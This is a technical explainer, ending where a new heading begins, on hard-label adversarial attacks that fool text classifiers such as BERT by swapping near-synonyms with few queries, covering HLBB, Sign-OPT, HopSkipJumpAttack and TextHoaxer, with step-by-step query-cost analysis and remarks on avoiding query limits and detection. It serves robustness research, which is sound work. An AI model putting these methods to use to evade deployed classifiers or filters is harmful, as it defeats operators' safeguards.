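# Gradient estimation in hard-label text attacks with few queries

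## The attack setting and the limit on queries

A text classifier assigns a piece of writing to one of a fixed set of categories, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review. Neural classifiers that are accurate on ordinary text often assign a different category when someone swaps a word or two for near-synonyms, even where a human reader would notice little difference. Researchers call the altered text an adversarial example and the procedure that finds it an attack. They use attacks to measure how robust a classifier is, and sometimes to retrain it on the texts it misclassified.

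In a hard-label text attack, the attacker can submit texts to the classifier but sees only the label it returns for each one. Since 2022, several such attacks have tried to use these labels to estimate a gradient, the direction of change that brings the fastest improvement. TextHoaxer probes for it with random vectors and LeapAttack with real replacement words, while some later attacks don't use a gradient. The choice of method matters most when the attacker can submit only a few texts, and the number that researchers regard as few has dropped from 1,000 to as low as 50.

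### The problem

Write a text of n words as x = [w₁, w₂, …, wₙ], and the classifier under test, the target classifier, as f, so that f(x) is the label it returns. Attackers work only on texts that f labels correctly. Each word wᵢ has a candidate set S(wᵢ), which holds the words allowed to replace it, usually 50 of them, together with wᵢ itself. Picking one word from each set gives an altered text x′. Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi (2020), in *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting*, set the goal that most later attacks have kept:

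x* = argmax Sim(x, x′), subject to f(x′) ≠ f(x)

The attacker wants the text closest in meaning to the original among all those that get a different label. Sim stands for semantic similarity. To compute it, the attacker feeds both texts to a sentence encoder, a neural network that turns a sentence into a vector, and takes the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. A value of 1 means the vectors point the same way. The encoder runs on the attacker's own machine, so computing Sim uses no queries to f.

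Papers also report the perturbation rate, the share of words changed. *PivotAttack* (Liang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) defines it as (1/n) Σ 1(wᵢ ≠ wᵢ′), where the term inside the sum is 1 if the i-th word was changed and 0 otherwise. Changing two words in a 20-word review gives a rate of 10%.

With unlimited queries and computing time, an attacker could rank every possible x′ by similarity, submit them in that order, and stop at the first one that changes the label. But a 20-word text with 51 entries in each candidate set has 51²⁰ (about 10³⁴) versions, so an attack is a rule for choosing which few hundred of them to submit.

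### What the attacker can see

*HQA-Attack* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a white-box setting in which the attacker has the training data, architecture and parameters, and can compute gradients directly. In the score-based setting, also called soft-label, the attacker gets the probability that the classifier assigns to each category. The attacker can then rank the words of a text by removing each one and measuring how far the probability of the correct label falls, and start with the words that cause the largest falls. In the hard-label setting, the attacker gets only the top label. Liu and colleagues argue that most real services hide their scores, which is the usual reason for studying this setting. *TextDecepter* (2020) and a paper by Maheshwary and colleagues, which appeared four months apart, both claim to present the first hard-label attack on text classifiers.

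Moving from scores to labels removes most of the information. Suppose that replacing "wonderful" lowers the probability of "positive" from 0.97 to 0.61. A score-based attacker learns from the drop that the word is important, while a hard-label attacker gets "positive" both times and learns only that this swap was not enough. Since the attacker's goal depends only on whether the label changed, each query has two possible outcomes and yields at most one bit, which it reaches only if both outcomes were equally likely beforehand. If one swap in twenty changes the label, a query yields about 0.29 bits on average.

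An attack cannot use derivatives directly, because a derivative describes how an output responds to an arbitrarily small change of input, and a change from one word to another is never arbitrarily small. Even if words formed a continuum, the label would be constant on each side of the decision boundary, the border between texts that get the original label and texts that get another. Its derivative would therefore be zero away from the boundary and undefined on it. Gradient-based attacks deal with the discreteness of words by searching in a space where words have coordinates.

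### Counter-fitted word vectors

Those coordinates come from a word embedding, which assigns each word a vector based on the words that tend to appear around it. Words from similar contexts end up close together, including opposites as well as synonyms. *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints* (Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of GloVe, a widely used embedding in which the five nearest neighbours of "expensive" include "cheaper" and "inexpensive". An attack that replaced "expensive" with either word would change the label by changing the meaning, so it would not test robustness. The survey *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (2021) gives this as the reason synonym attacks tend to use counter-fitted vectors.

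Counter-fitting adjusts an existing embedding using lists of known synonyms and antonyms. It measures the distance between two words as d = 1 − cos(u, v), where u and v are their vectors, and minimises the sum of three penalties:

- For each antonym pair, max(0, 1 − d), which disappears once the two vectors are at right angles or further apart.
- For each synonym pair, d itself, which disappears only when the two vectors point the same way.
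- For each word and its close neighbours in the original embedding, the amount by which their distance has grown. This keeps the rest of the space roughly in place.

Mrkšić and colleagues weighted the three penalties equally and used 31,828 synonym pairs and 12,802 antonym pairs over a vocabulary of 76,427 words. The procedure took less than two minutes on a laptop. Afterwards, the neighbours of "expensive" were "costly", "pricy", "overpriced", "pricey" and "afford". On SimLex-999, a set of word pairs that people have ranked by similarity, the correlation with the human ranking rose from 0.69 to 0.74 for their best starting vectors.

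Two properties of these vectors matter for any calculation about directions in the space. Their dimension is 300: the best-scoring file in the repository that Mrkšić released comes from the 300-dimensional Paragram vectors, and counter-fitting moves vectors without adding or removing coordinates. Their length is less clear-cut. All three penalties depend on cosines, which ignore length, so the objective does not fix it. The evidence for unit length is a remark by Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, that normalised vectors are typical for counter-fitted embeddings. If both vectors have length 1, then

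‖u − v‖² = 2 − 2 cos(u, v)

and ranking neighbours by distance gives the same order as ranking them by cosine. A candidate with cosine 0.9 to the original word lies about 0.45 away from it, and one with cosine 0.5 lies exactly 1 away. The vector u − v is the difference vector, which gradient-based attacks use to represent replacing the second word with the first.

A word's fifty neighbours usually include many that aren't true synonyms. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (2022) lists the counter-fitted neighbours of "on", including "circa", "dated", "relation", and the French and Spanish prepositions "sur" and "sobre". Maheshwary and colleagues leave common function words alone and drop candidates with a different part of speech, which removes the worst cases, but attacks of this kind still make many doubtful swaps. Morris and colleagues asked people whether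 the changes made by two score-based attacks that use counter-fitted neighbours preserved the meaning of the text. The average ratings were 3.28 and 2.70 on a scale where 4 means "agree".

### Random initialisation and restoring original words

Most hard-label attacks begin with two steps from Maheshwary and colleagues. In the first, random initialisation, the attacker replaces words one at a time with random members of their candidate sets, submitting the text after each replacement, until the label changes. Maheshwary and colleagues stop after 30% of the words. Liu and colleagues describe a version without this cap that goes through the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. In the second step, the attacker restores original words one at a time for as long as the text stays misclassified.

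In this example, the target classifier labels the eight-word review "It's weird, wonderful, and not necessarily for kids" negative. The final text below is a published result from Maheshwary and colleagues' attack on BERT, a widely used language model. The steps leading to it are invented for illustration and follow the version without the cap.

1. The attacker replaces "kids" with "youngsters". The label is still negative.
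2. The attacker also replaces "weird" with "odd". Still negative.
3. The attacker also replaces "necessarily" with "definitely". The label changes to positive, and initialisation ends after three queries with a perturbation rate of 37.5%.
4. The attacker now tests each substitution by undoing it alone. With "kids" back in place the label stays positive, and likewise with "weird". With "necessarily" back it returns to negative. That makes three more queries.
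5. The attacker sorts the two harmless restorations by semantic similarity and applies them cumulatively, checking the label each time. Both succeed, at a cost of two queries.

The final text is "It's weird, wonderful, and not definitely for kids", with one word in eight changed. The process took eight queries, two of them redundant. Undoing only the last substitution recreates the text from step 2, whose label the attacker already has, and the first cumulative restoration repeats a test from step 4. Storing earlier answers would avoid both queries.

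The order in which words are restored can matter, because each restoration changes the similarity scores for the remaining words. Liu and colleagues therefore recompute the scores after every restoration. Computing similarity uses no queries, but checking the label does, and their procedure needs between m and m(m + 1)/2 queries for m changed words. For eight changed words, that is between 8 and 36 queries.

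Restoring accounts for much of the reduction in changed words in these attacks. In the tests by Maheshwary and colleagues against BERT, initialisation alone left 24.3% of words changed in Yelp reviews. Restoring brought this down to 9.7%, and their full attack to 6.7%. Initialisation determines whether the attack succeeds, because the later steps only improve a misclassified text that it has already found. This is why papers that share the same initialisation report identical success rates and are compared on similarity and perturbation rate. The starting text can be very poor. In *LeapAttack*, Ye, Chen and colleagues measured initialisation on its own against a convolutional network and found that it changed 38.9% of the words in short film reviews and left an average similarity of 0.18. Liang and colleagues object that working back from such a text wastes queries, and their attack starts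 from the original instead.

### HLBB and the cost of a population

Later papers call the attack by Maheshwary and colleagues HLBB, HLGA or HLA. After the two steps above, the attack improves the text with a genetic algorithm, a search that keeps a population of solutions and creates new ones from the better ones.

The genetic search used by Maheshwary and colleagues relies on mutation at one changed position. The attacker puts the original word back and keeps it if the text stays misclassified. If not, the attacker tries every word in the candidate set at that position, discards the texts that regain the original label, and keeps the one most similar to x. Mutating the restored text at each changed position gives the first population. Each later generation selects two parents, favouring those more similar to x, and produces children by taking each word at random from either parent. The attacker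 discards children that get the original label or are less similar to x than the best text so far, then mutates the rest at a random position. Maheshwary and colleagues used a population of 30 and up to 100 generations.

Each of those checks is a query. One mutation can take 51 queries, one for the original word and 50 for the candidates. A generation of 29 children takes 29 queries to check the children and, if all survive and need a full mutation, another 29 × 51 = 1,479. Actual generations take fewer, because many children drop out and many words are already back in their original form. Even so, Ye, Chen and colleagues found that HLBB needed 1,905 queries to converge on short film reviews and 10,431 on Yelp reviews, with BERT as the target. Ye, Miao and colleagues, in *TextHoaxer*, attribute this to the population, because the attacker uses queries to repeat the same operation for different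 members. They keep a single text instead, as do most later attacks.

With enough queries, HLBB reduced BERT's accuracy on short film reviews from 86.0% to 7.4% while changing 10.7% of the words on average.

### How many queries count as few

Commercial services charge for requests or cap them. In 2022, according to Ye, Chen and colleagues, Microsoft's Azure Text Analytics allowed 5,000 free requests a month. At the rate above, HLBB would use up two months' allowance on one Yelp review, while an attack that needs 100 queries could test 50 texts in a month. Service operators also restrict queries as a defence, as Ye, Miao and colleagues point out. Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026) add in *LBA* that attackers risk detection because a long run of almost identical texts is conspicuous. The number of queries also matters to someone testing their own classifier, since 1,000 test texts at 1,000 queries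 each require a million calls.

The query budget is the number of texts the attacker may submit for one input. In 2022 Ye, Miao and colleagues set it at 1,000 and called this relatively tight. Liu and colleagues kept 1,000 for their main comparison in 2024, but allowed only 350 when they tested attacks on the Google Cloud and Alibaba Cloud language services, using 100 film reviews of at least 20 words. Budgets in 2026 are much smaller. Liang and colleagues use a flat 100 for their main results. Guo and colleagues scale the budget to the length of the text, based on the average number of queries that TextFooler, a score-based attack, needs. Their budget includes the queries spent on initialisation.

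| Dataset | Average words | TextFooler, average queries | Tiny budget | Tight budget | Moderate budget | HLBB, queries to converge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR (short film reviews) | 20 | 110 | 50 | 100 | 150 | 1,905 |
| AG (news) | 43 | 255 | 100 | 200 | 300 | 7,137 |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 152 | 406 | 200 | 400 | 600 | 10,431 |
| IMDB (long film reviews) | 215 | 733 | 400 | 700 | 1,000 | 10,004 |

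The last column comes from the LeapAttack experiments and the others from Guo and colleagues.

A fixed query budget covers a smaller share of the possible changes to a longer text. With 50 replacements per word, 1,000 queries are enough to try every one-word change to a 20-word review, so the "tight" budget of 2022 was generous for short texts. For a 215-word review, the same budget covers less than a tenth of the one-word changes. Guo and colleagues' smallest budgets allow between 1.3 and 2.5 queries per word of text, including the queries used for initialisation.

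## How a gradient can be estimated from labels alone

The methods of gradient estimation used in text attacks come from attacks on image classifiers. An image is a list of pixel values, so an attacker can change it by any amount in any direction. Close to the decision boundary, a tiny step changes the label in some directions but not in others, so the label returned after each step gives some information about the gradient.

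*Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2025) calls the two ways to collect this information ray search and boundary search. In ray search, the attacker measures the distance to the boundary in a given direction, then changes the direction to shorten that distance. In boundary search, the attacker starts at a point on the boundary and tries small random steps. TextHoaxer builds on ray search and LeapAttack on boundary search.

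### Ray search: OPT and Sign-OPT

Cheng, Le and colleagues (2018), in *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack*, introduced ray search with an attack called OPT. Starting from the original image x, the attacker picks a direction θ and moves along it until the label changes. The distance covered is

g(θ) = the smallest λ > 0 for which f(x + λθ/‖θ‖) ≠ f(x)

Unlike f, which returns only a label, g returns a number that usually changes smoothly with direction. The attacker looks for the direction with the smallest g, because the nearest misclassified image lies in that direction.

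Finding one value of g takes many queries. The attacker starts with two images, one with the original label and one with another label, and runs a binary search for the boundary between them. At each step, the attacker submits the midpoint and keeps the half in which the label changes. Ten halvings locate the boundary to within a thousandth of the starting interval.

To decide how to turn θ, the attacker draws a random Gaussian vector u and compares the distances before and after a small turn towards it:

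ĝ = [(g(θ + βu) − g(θ)) / β] · u

The term in square brackets is the slope of g in the direction u. One such estimate is very noisy, so Cheng and colleagues average 20 of them, with β = 0.005, and move θ in the opposite direction. Each step requires 21 distances, each found by its own binary search. OPT's lowest reported query count on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, was about 71,000 per image.

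Much of this expense goes into measuring how much the distance changed. Cheng, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Sign-OPT*, measure only whether it grew or shrank, which takes one query. The attacker goes the old distance g(θ) in the new direction and submits the image found there. If it is already misclassified, the boundary is nearer in the new direction, and if it still gets the original label, the boundary is farther away. With k random vectors the estimate becomes

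ĝ = (1/k) Σ sᵢuᵢ

where sᵢ is +1 if the image at the old distance keeps the original label and −1 if it doesn't. A turn that shortens the distance greatly now counts no more than one that barely shortens it, but the saving more than makes up for this. With k = 200 and 30,000 queries per ImageNet photograph, Sign-OPT reached an average distance of 2.99 from the original, against 16.77 for OPT.

### Boundary search: HopSkipJumpAttack

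Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, estimate a different gradient. They consider the margin S, the highest probability the classifier gives to any wrong category minus the probability it gives to the original one. S is negative for correctly classified images, positive for misclassified ones and zero on the boundary. The attacker can't see S, but the label reveals its sign, φ: +1 for a misclassified image and −1 for one with the original label. From a point z on the boundary, the attacker takes k random steps of length δ and averages them, weighted by the sign:

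v = (1/k) Σ φ(z + δuᵢ) uᵢ

Here the uᵢ are random vectors of length 1. The estimate averages the steps, keeping those that lead to misclassification as they are and reversing those that lead back to the original label. An average over random samples like this is called a Monte Carlo estimate. Chen and colleagues prove that the direction of its expected value approaches that of the true gradient as δ shrinks.

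In each round of the attack, the attacker first estimates the gradient, using 100 random steps in the first round and more in later ones. The attacker then moves along the estimate, halving the length of the move until it ends at a misclassified image. Finally, the attacker uses a binary search between this image and the original to return to the boundary, at a point closer to the original than before if the round has gone well.

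The binary search matters because the estimator works only near the boundary. In many dimensions, a random step is almost at right angles to any fixed direction, including the gradient. In 300 dimensions, a step of length δ typically moves only about 0.06δ towards or away from the boundary. If z lies 0.1δ from a flat boundary, about 4 steps in 100 cross it. At 0.2δ, about 3 in 10,000 do. The attacker then gets the same label almost every time, so v is close to an equally weighted average of random vectors, which is noise.

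Chen and colleagues reduce this problem by subtracting the average label φ̄:

v = (1/(k − 1)) Σ (φ(z + δuᵢ) − φ̄) uᵢ

The subtraction makes a few steps that cross the boundary stand out against the many that don't. If no step crosses, the estimate is zero and the queries are wasted. The attack therefore uses a binary search to locate the boundary very precisely. Under its rule for Euclidean distance, the search takes 13 queries in 300 dimensions and 26 for a colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels.

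Like HopSkipJumpAttack, Sign-OPT depends on a precise boundary point, because its test images all lie at the distance g(θ). Both estimators sum random vectors whose signs come from labels, and Cheng and colleagues found that the two attacks needed similar numbers of queries.

### How accurate an estimate the queries buy

Both have the same form, so one calculation covers them. It assumes the best case for the attacker, a flat boundary and a starting point exactly on it. Let r be the true gradient scaled to length 1, m the number of dimensions, and u₁, …, u_k independent Gaussian vectors whose coordinates have mean 0 and variance 1. Each label gives the sign of r · uᵢ, and the estimate is v = Σ sign(r · uᵢ) uᵢ. Dividing by k would not change its direction.

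1. Along r, each vector contributes |r · uᵢ|, the absolute value of a standard normal variable, which averages √(2/π) ≈ 0.80. The k contributions add up to about k√(2/π).
2. There are m − 1 further dimensions at right angles to r. The labels carry no information about these, so the contributions are random and partly cancel. Their sum is typically about √k in each dimension, or √(k(m − 1)) over all of them.
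3. The cosine of the angle between v and r is the length along r divided by the total length:

cos ≈ √(2/π) / √(2/π + (m − 1)/k)

A single word vector has 300 dimensions. With k = 5 queries the cosine is 0.80/√(0.64 + 59.8), or 0.10, and with k = 200 it is 0.80/√(0.64 + 1.50), or 0.55. A cosine of 0.5 requires k ≈ π(m − 1)/6, roughly one query for every two dimensions. That is 157 queries for one word and 785 for five changed words estimated jointly, where m is 1,500. Estimating the five words separately would take the same total number of queries.

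Ma and colleagues provide a check. They derive the exact expected cosine for a version of Sign-OPT whose random vectors are all at right angles to one another:

E[cos] = √k · Γ(m/2) / (√π · Γ((m + 1)/2))

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. With a single vector there is nothing for it to be at right angles to, so the two formulas should agree, and both give 0.046 in 300 dimensions. With more vectors the orthogonal version does better, because independent vectors overlap and partly repeat one another.

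| Queries | One word, independent | One word, orthogonal | Five words, independent | Five words, orthogonal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 50 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| 200 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| Needed for a cosine of 0.5 | 157 | 118 | 785 | 589 |

These figures give a sense of scale but don't describe any particular text attack. The cosine is the gain from a short step along the estimate divided by the gain from an equally short step along the true gradient, so at 0.10 the step gains a tenth of the possible improvement. The 50 queries that Guo and colleagues allow for a short film review would cover one estimate for one word, with a cosine of about 0.3, and leave none for initialisation or for acting on the estimate. Even the 1,000 queries of 2022 would cover only one estimate for five words at a cosine of 0.5.

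### How image attackers reduce the cost

A colour photograph of 299 × 299 pixels has 268,203 dimensions, so the formula gives a cosine of only about 0.02 for 200 queries. Image attacks still succeed, partly because they take many steps. On a flat boundary, every vector contributes a positive amount along r, so the estimate always has a positive component along r, and many weak steps still make progress.

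An attack can also succeed with a very incomplete gradient. In *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks*, Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly (2019) perturbed images using gradient signs, only some of which were correct. Correct signs for the 30% of coordinates with the largest gradients were enough to make three networks misclassify about 70% of images. This experiment did not measure how many labels an attack needs to estimate that much of the gradient.

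Searching fewer dimensions can reduce the number of labels an attack needs. In *Simple and Efficient Hard Label Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, Shukla, Sahu and colleagues (2021) used 972 numbers to describe a change to an ImageNet photograph, then expanded them into a full-size pattern. They chose each query with Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the earlier answers and doesn't estimate a gradient. They presented this as the first hard-label attack designed for budgets below 1,000 queries.

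Another approach is to start from a guess at the gradient. An attacker with a similar classifier, called a surrogate, can compute that classifier's gradient without querying the target. Even a poor guess can be more useful than a random vector. For a 32 × 32 colour image and 200 vectors, Ma and colleagues calculate that adding a surrogate's gradient to Sign-OPT helps once its cosine with the true gradient exceeds 0.014, but starts to hurt above 0.611, because Sign-OPT gives an excellent guess the same weight as a random vector. Their fuller method, Prior-OPT, therefore uses extra queries to measure how much weight to give each guess.

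*Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tested both remedies, along with momentum, which carries over part of the movement from earlier steps. The target was Inception-v4, an ImageNet classifier, and an attack counted as successful if the altered image lay within about 16.4 of the original. After 2,000 queries, the average distance was 48.2 for Sign-OPT and 46.6 with momentum added. Restricting the random vectors to 9,408 dimensions reduced it to 25.0, and adding the gradients of two surrogates instead reduced it to 9.9. By 10,000 queries, even plain Sign-OPT had reached 8.8. Better estimation can thus save thousands of queries, but the attacks still need thousands, and most of the saving comes from knowledge the attacker has before the first query.

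At a few hundred queries, the best recent results come from attacks that don't average random vectors. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces DPAttack, which fixes the size of the change to every pixel and searches only over its sign. It chooses the first pattern of signs using the frequencies present in the image, then flips the signs of whole groups of pixels and keeps the flips that bring the boundary closer. Against ResNet-50, another ImageNet classifier, with the change to any pixel limited to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, DPAttack succeeded on 55% of images within 50 queries and 92% within 500, compared with 6% and 20.5% for HopSkipJumpAttack.

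The comparison probably exaggerates the gap between DPAttack and HopSkipJumpAttack. In these tests, HopSkipJumpAttack still had a success rate of 21% after 5,000 queries. Chen and colleagues, who also attacked a 50-layer ResNet, reported a median change of 0.017 at that point, which implies success on more than half of their images under the same limit on the size of the change. DPAttack still ranks higher at small query budgets, because it reached 97.5% with 1,000 queries, while Chen and colleagues' median of 0.057 at that budget implies success on fewer than half of their images.

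### What breaks in text

Each of these attacks relies on the attacker being able to submit any point in the space. When the input is text, the attacker loses this ability at three stages.

The binary search is the first step that fails on text. In the film review from the previous section, the classifier returns "negative" with "necessarily" and "positive" with "definitely", so the boundary lies between the two. An image attacker would submit the midpoint, but the midpoint between two word vectors generally doesn't correspond to a word, and the classifier accepts only words. The nearest equivalent is to restore original words, which stops at a text one substitution away from the original label. That substitution can be a long way in the embedding space, so most trial substitutions from such a text may return the same label, and the Monte Carlo estimate then becomes noise.

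The attacker can't choose the length of a step either. HopSkipJumpAttack sets δ to the distance from the original divided by the number of dimensions, which for one changed word would be 1/300 of that distance. The length of a real substitution is fixed by the difference between the two word vectors, and for a text with one changed word it is often comparable to the whole distance from the original. The boundary may bend over such a length, in which case the label no longer describes the slope at the starting point. When a move fails, the attacker can't halve it and try again. The label also may not vary smoothly across this space, because the classifier doesn't use the counter-fitted vectors, and two words that are close together in the attacker's space may be far apart in the classifier's.

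Finally, a gradient step ends at a point that doesn't correspond to a word, so the attacker has to use a word from the candidate set instead. If the directions to 50 candidates were spread evenly over 300 dimensions, the best would have a cosine of only about 0.13 with the gradient, even if the attacker knew the gradient perfectly. This is a rough guide, because real candidates are all neighbours of one word and are not spread evenly.

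In text, the gradient serves mainly to rank the candidates. Under the same assumption of even spread, the cosine from the table equals the correlation between the candidates' estimated and true scores. With five queries and a cosine of 0.10, choosing the top-ranked candidate gives about a tenth of the improvement over a random choice that the true gradient would give. Ranking 50 candidates requires only part of the gradient, because the difference vectors to them span at most 50 of the 300 dimensions and the rest of the gradient doesn't affect the order. If the attacker could restrict the probes to those 50 dimensions, at a flat boundary and with steps of any length, a cosine of 0.5 would take about 26 queries instead of 157.

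## Estimating with random directions in the embedding space

TextHoaxer, the attack that Ye, Miao and colleagues published in 2022, applies ray search to text. An attacker can't submit a point that lies between words, so TextHoaxer freely changes a matrix of real numbers and converts it into words whenever it has to submit a text. The changes start from random vectors in the embedding space, which are virtual directions because they need not point to any real word.

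### The perturbation matrix

For a text of n words, the attacker stacks the word vectors into a matrix E with n rows and 300 columns. Random initialisation supplies a misclassified text, whose vectors form a second matrix, E₀. The perturbation matrix is P₀ = E₀ − E, so the rows of unchanged words are zero. In the review "It's weird, wonderful, and not definitely for kids", "definitely" has replaced "necessarily", so seven of the eight rows are zero and the other is the vector of "definitely" minus that of "necessarily".

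To turn a matrix P back into text, the attacker adds it to E and picks the candidate word nearest to each row of the sum by straight-line distance. The candidates include the original word, so a short row of P usually leaves that word unchanged. Every altered version of a text has a matrix of the same shape, so the attacker can add and scale these matrices as an image attacker adds and scales pixel values.

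Ye, Miao and colleagues also split each row into a magnitude and a direction, pᵢ = γᵢρᵢ, and update the two parts in turn. They set every γᵢ to 0.3 at the start, regardless of the row's length, so in practice γᵢ is an adjustable scale factor for each word and ρᵢ need not be a unit vector. For example, a row of length 0.9 starts with a ρᵢ of length 3.

### The objective

The attacker looks for the matrix that minimises

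L(P) = −λ₁ Sim(x, x′) + λ₂ Σ‖pᵢ‖² + λ₃ Σ|γᵢ|, subject to f(x′) ≠ f(x)

where x′ is the text that P decodes to, λ₁ = 1 and λ₂ = λ₃ = 0.1.

- The similarity term rewards texts with a high semantic similarity to the original.
- The pair-wise term penalises the squared length of each difference vector, and so favours replacements that lie close to the word they replace.
- The sparsity term penalises the magnitudes and is meant to keep the number of changed words low.

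Ye, Miao and colleagues added the last two terms because a step that improves similarity can alter every row of P, including the rows of words that did not need changing. With these weights, the pair-wise term is substantial. If the word vectors have length 1, a replacement with a cosine of 0.5 to the original word adds a penalty of 0.1, the same as a fall in similarity from 0.80 to 0.70. A replacement with a cosine of 0.9 adds only 0.02.

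### One iteration

1. The attacker draws a matrix U of random numbers from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero, in the same shape as P, and forms V = P + βU, with β = 0.5.
2. The attacker decodes each row of V to the nearest word in its candidate set.
3. Starting again from the original text, the attacker inserts the decoded words one at a time, in descending order of the length of their rows in V, and stops as soon as the label changes. The result is a probe text, v′.
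4. The attacker computes Δ = Sim(x, v′) − Sim(x, x′), the gain or loss in similarity compared with the current text.
5. The gradient estimate for each row is gᵢ = −(Δ/β)uᵢ, where uᵢ is the matching row of U.
6. The attacker updates each row: pᵢ ← pᵢ − η₁(gᵢ + 2λ₂pᵢ), with η₁ = 0.3.
7. The attacker updates the magnitudes γᵢ, which rescales the rows again.
8. The attacker decodes the new P into a new text. Across all iterations, the attacker keeps the misclassified text with the highest similarity.

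With the published settings, step 6 simplifies to pᵢ ← 0.94pᵢ + 0.6Δuᵢ. Each row shrinks by 6%, then moves along its random vector if the probe was more similar to the original than the current text was, or against it if less similar.

Suppose the current text is the review above, with a similarity of 0.80. (The numbers and replacements are invented.) The longest row of V belongs to "wonderful" and decodes to "marvellous". The attacker submits the original review with that one change, and the label is still negative. The next longest row belongs to "necessarily" and decodes to "inevitably". With both changes the label becomes positive, so the probe is complete after two queries. If the resulting text has a similarity of 0.84, then Δ = 0.04 and the attacker adds 0.024uᵢ to every row.

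"Every row" includes the one for "kids", although the attacker never reached that word and its random vector had no effect on the probe's similarity. Δ measures the joint effect of the inserted words, but the update applies it equally to all positions. In a long text, the label may change after the attacker has reached only a small share of the words, and most of the update is then noise.

### A gradient of similarity

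The formula in step 5 comes from OPT, which Ye, Miao and colleagues say they followed. It uses similarity instead of distance to the boundary, and one random vector per step where OPT averages 20. The estimate is thus a gradient of semantic similarity, not of the classifier's scores or of the margin that HopSkipJumpAttack uses, and the label only constrains which texts are acceptable. *TextHoaxer* is not unusual in this. *TextHacker* (2022) criticizes earlier hard-label attacks in general for using labels only to evaluate altered texts and learning nothing more from them about the classifier.

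A gradient of similarity alone would be useless to an attacker, because following it far enough would lead back to the original text, where P = 0 and the label is correct. The stopping rule in step 3 prevents this. The attacker inserts words until the label changes, just as an attacker moves an image along a ray until it crosses the boundary, and measures similarity only at that point. If a draw of U happens to place influential words near the front, the label changes early, more of the original text remains, and the similarity is usually higher. The estimate therefore contains some information about the classifier, but only through the point at which the attacker stopped.

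A single random draw gives a very weak estimate of the gradient. A 20-word review has a perturbation matrix of 20 × 300 = 6,000 numbers, and a random vector in 6,000 dimensions, even with its sign chosen correctly, has an expected cosine of about 0.01 with the true gradient. For a 215-word review, the expected cosine is about 0.003. The high dimension of the embedding space is therefore a disadvantage when estimating a gradient from a handful of draws, although Ye, Miao and colleagues present it as an advantage because it lets the attacker represent many different substitutions.

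Averaging more draws would help, but each extra draw uses more queries because the attacker needs the label to know where the probe ends. An attacker could avoid these queries by measuring the similarity of the fully decoded text without looking for the crossing, but the estimated gradient would then contain no information about the classifier.

### The soft threshold

In step 7 the attacker updates each magnitude with

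γᵢ ← γᵢ − η₂(λ₁ ∂ℓ/∂γᵢ + θ(γᵢ)), with η₂ = 0.05

Here ℓ is the negative of the similarity. The attacker estimates its derivative by deleting the i-th word of the altered text and recomputing the similarity. The soft threshold function θ equals γᵢ − 0.1 when γᵢ is above 0.1, γᵢ + 0.1 when γᵢ is below −0.1, and zero in between.

Statisticians use soft thresholding because it produces exact zeros. The standard procedure applies the threshold at the end of each step, so any value that has fallen below it becomes zero and stays there unless the data term moves it away again. TextHoaxer's published equations instead treat the thresholded value, θ, as part of the gradient and subtract a twentieth of it. Taken literally, this sparsity term shrinks magnitudes but never removes a substitution. For example, a magnitude of 0.3 has θ = 0.2, so it falls to 0.29, then to about 0.28, and so on towards 0.1,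 where θ is zero and the shrinking stops.

Decoding restores the original word once a row has shrunk to less than half the length of its difference vector, because the original is then nearer than the replacement. If neither similarity estimate contributes anything, the pair-wise and sparsity terms together shrink a row to that point after eight iterations. A substitution therefore survives only if the random updates happen to support it, or if the attacker has already saved the text that contains it.

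### What an iteration costs

Decoding, computing similarity and updating the magnitudes use no queries. The attacker uses one query for each word inserted in step 3, until the label changes, and at least one to check the new text in step 8. That check takes one query if the attacker submits the complete text, but it can take as many as the probe did if the attacker inserts the words one at a time. An iteration in which the probe needs r insertions therefore takes between r + 1 and about 2r queries.

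The size of r depends on the variance of U, which Ye, Miao and colleagues do not give. Let σ be the standard deviation of each coordinate, and let D be the distance from a position's current word to another candidate. If the row of P still matches the current word, the probability that the noise makes the other candidate nearer than the current word is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds D/(2βσ). For β = 0.5, this threshold is D/σ.

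If σ = 1, a candidate at distance 1 overtakes the current word in 16% of draws, and one at distance 0.45 does so in 33%. With dozens of candidates per position, most positions decode to a new word. If the attacker instead scaled each row of U to length 1, σ would be 0.058, and even the candidate at distance 0.45 would almost never overtake the current word. The probe would then contain the same words as before, so the attacker would learn almost nothing from it.

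Noise strong enough to change words can obscure the information in P. With σ = 1, each row of βU has a length of about 8.7, while the difference vectors in P are rarely much longer than 1. The order of insertion depends on the length of the combined rows, so it becomes close to random, and each probe resembles a fresh random initialisation. A word with a difference vector of length 1 comes ahead of an unchanged word only about 55% of the time.

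In the LeapAttack experiments, random initialisation changed about eight words in a 20-word film review. If a probe needs as many changes, an iteration uses 9 to 16 queries. A budget of 1,000 queries then covers roughly 60 to 110 iterations, but a budget of 50 covers two to four after initialisation, and fewer if the attacker also restores original words first. In the HLBB experiments, initialisation changed 24.3% of the words in Yelp reviews. At that rate, an iteration on a 152-word review would use 38 to 74 queries, and 1,000 queries would cover only 13 to 25 iterations. The method as published draws noise for every position. Adding noise only to words that already differ from the original would take far fewer queries, about two to six per iteration with three changed words.

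### The case for virtual directions

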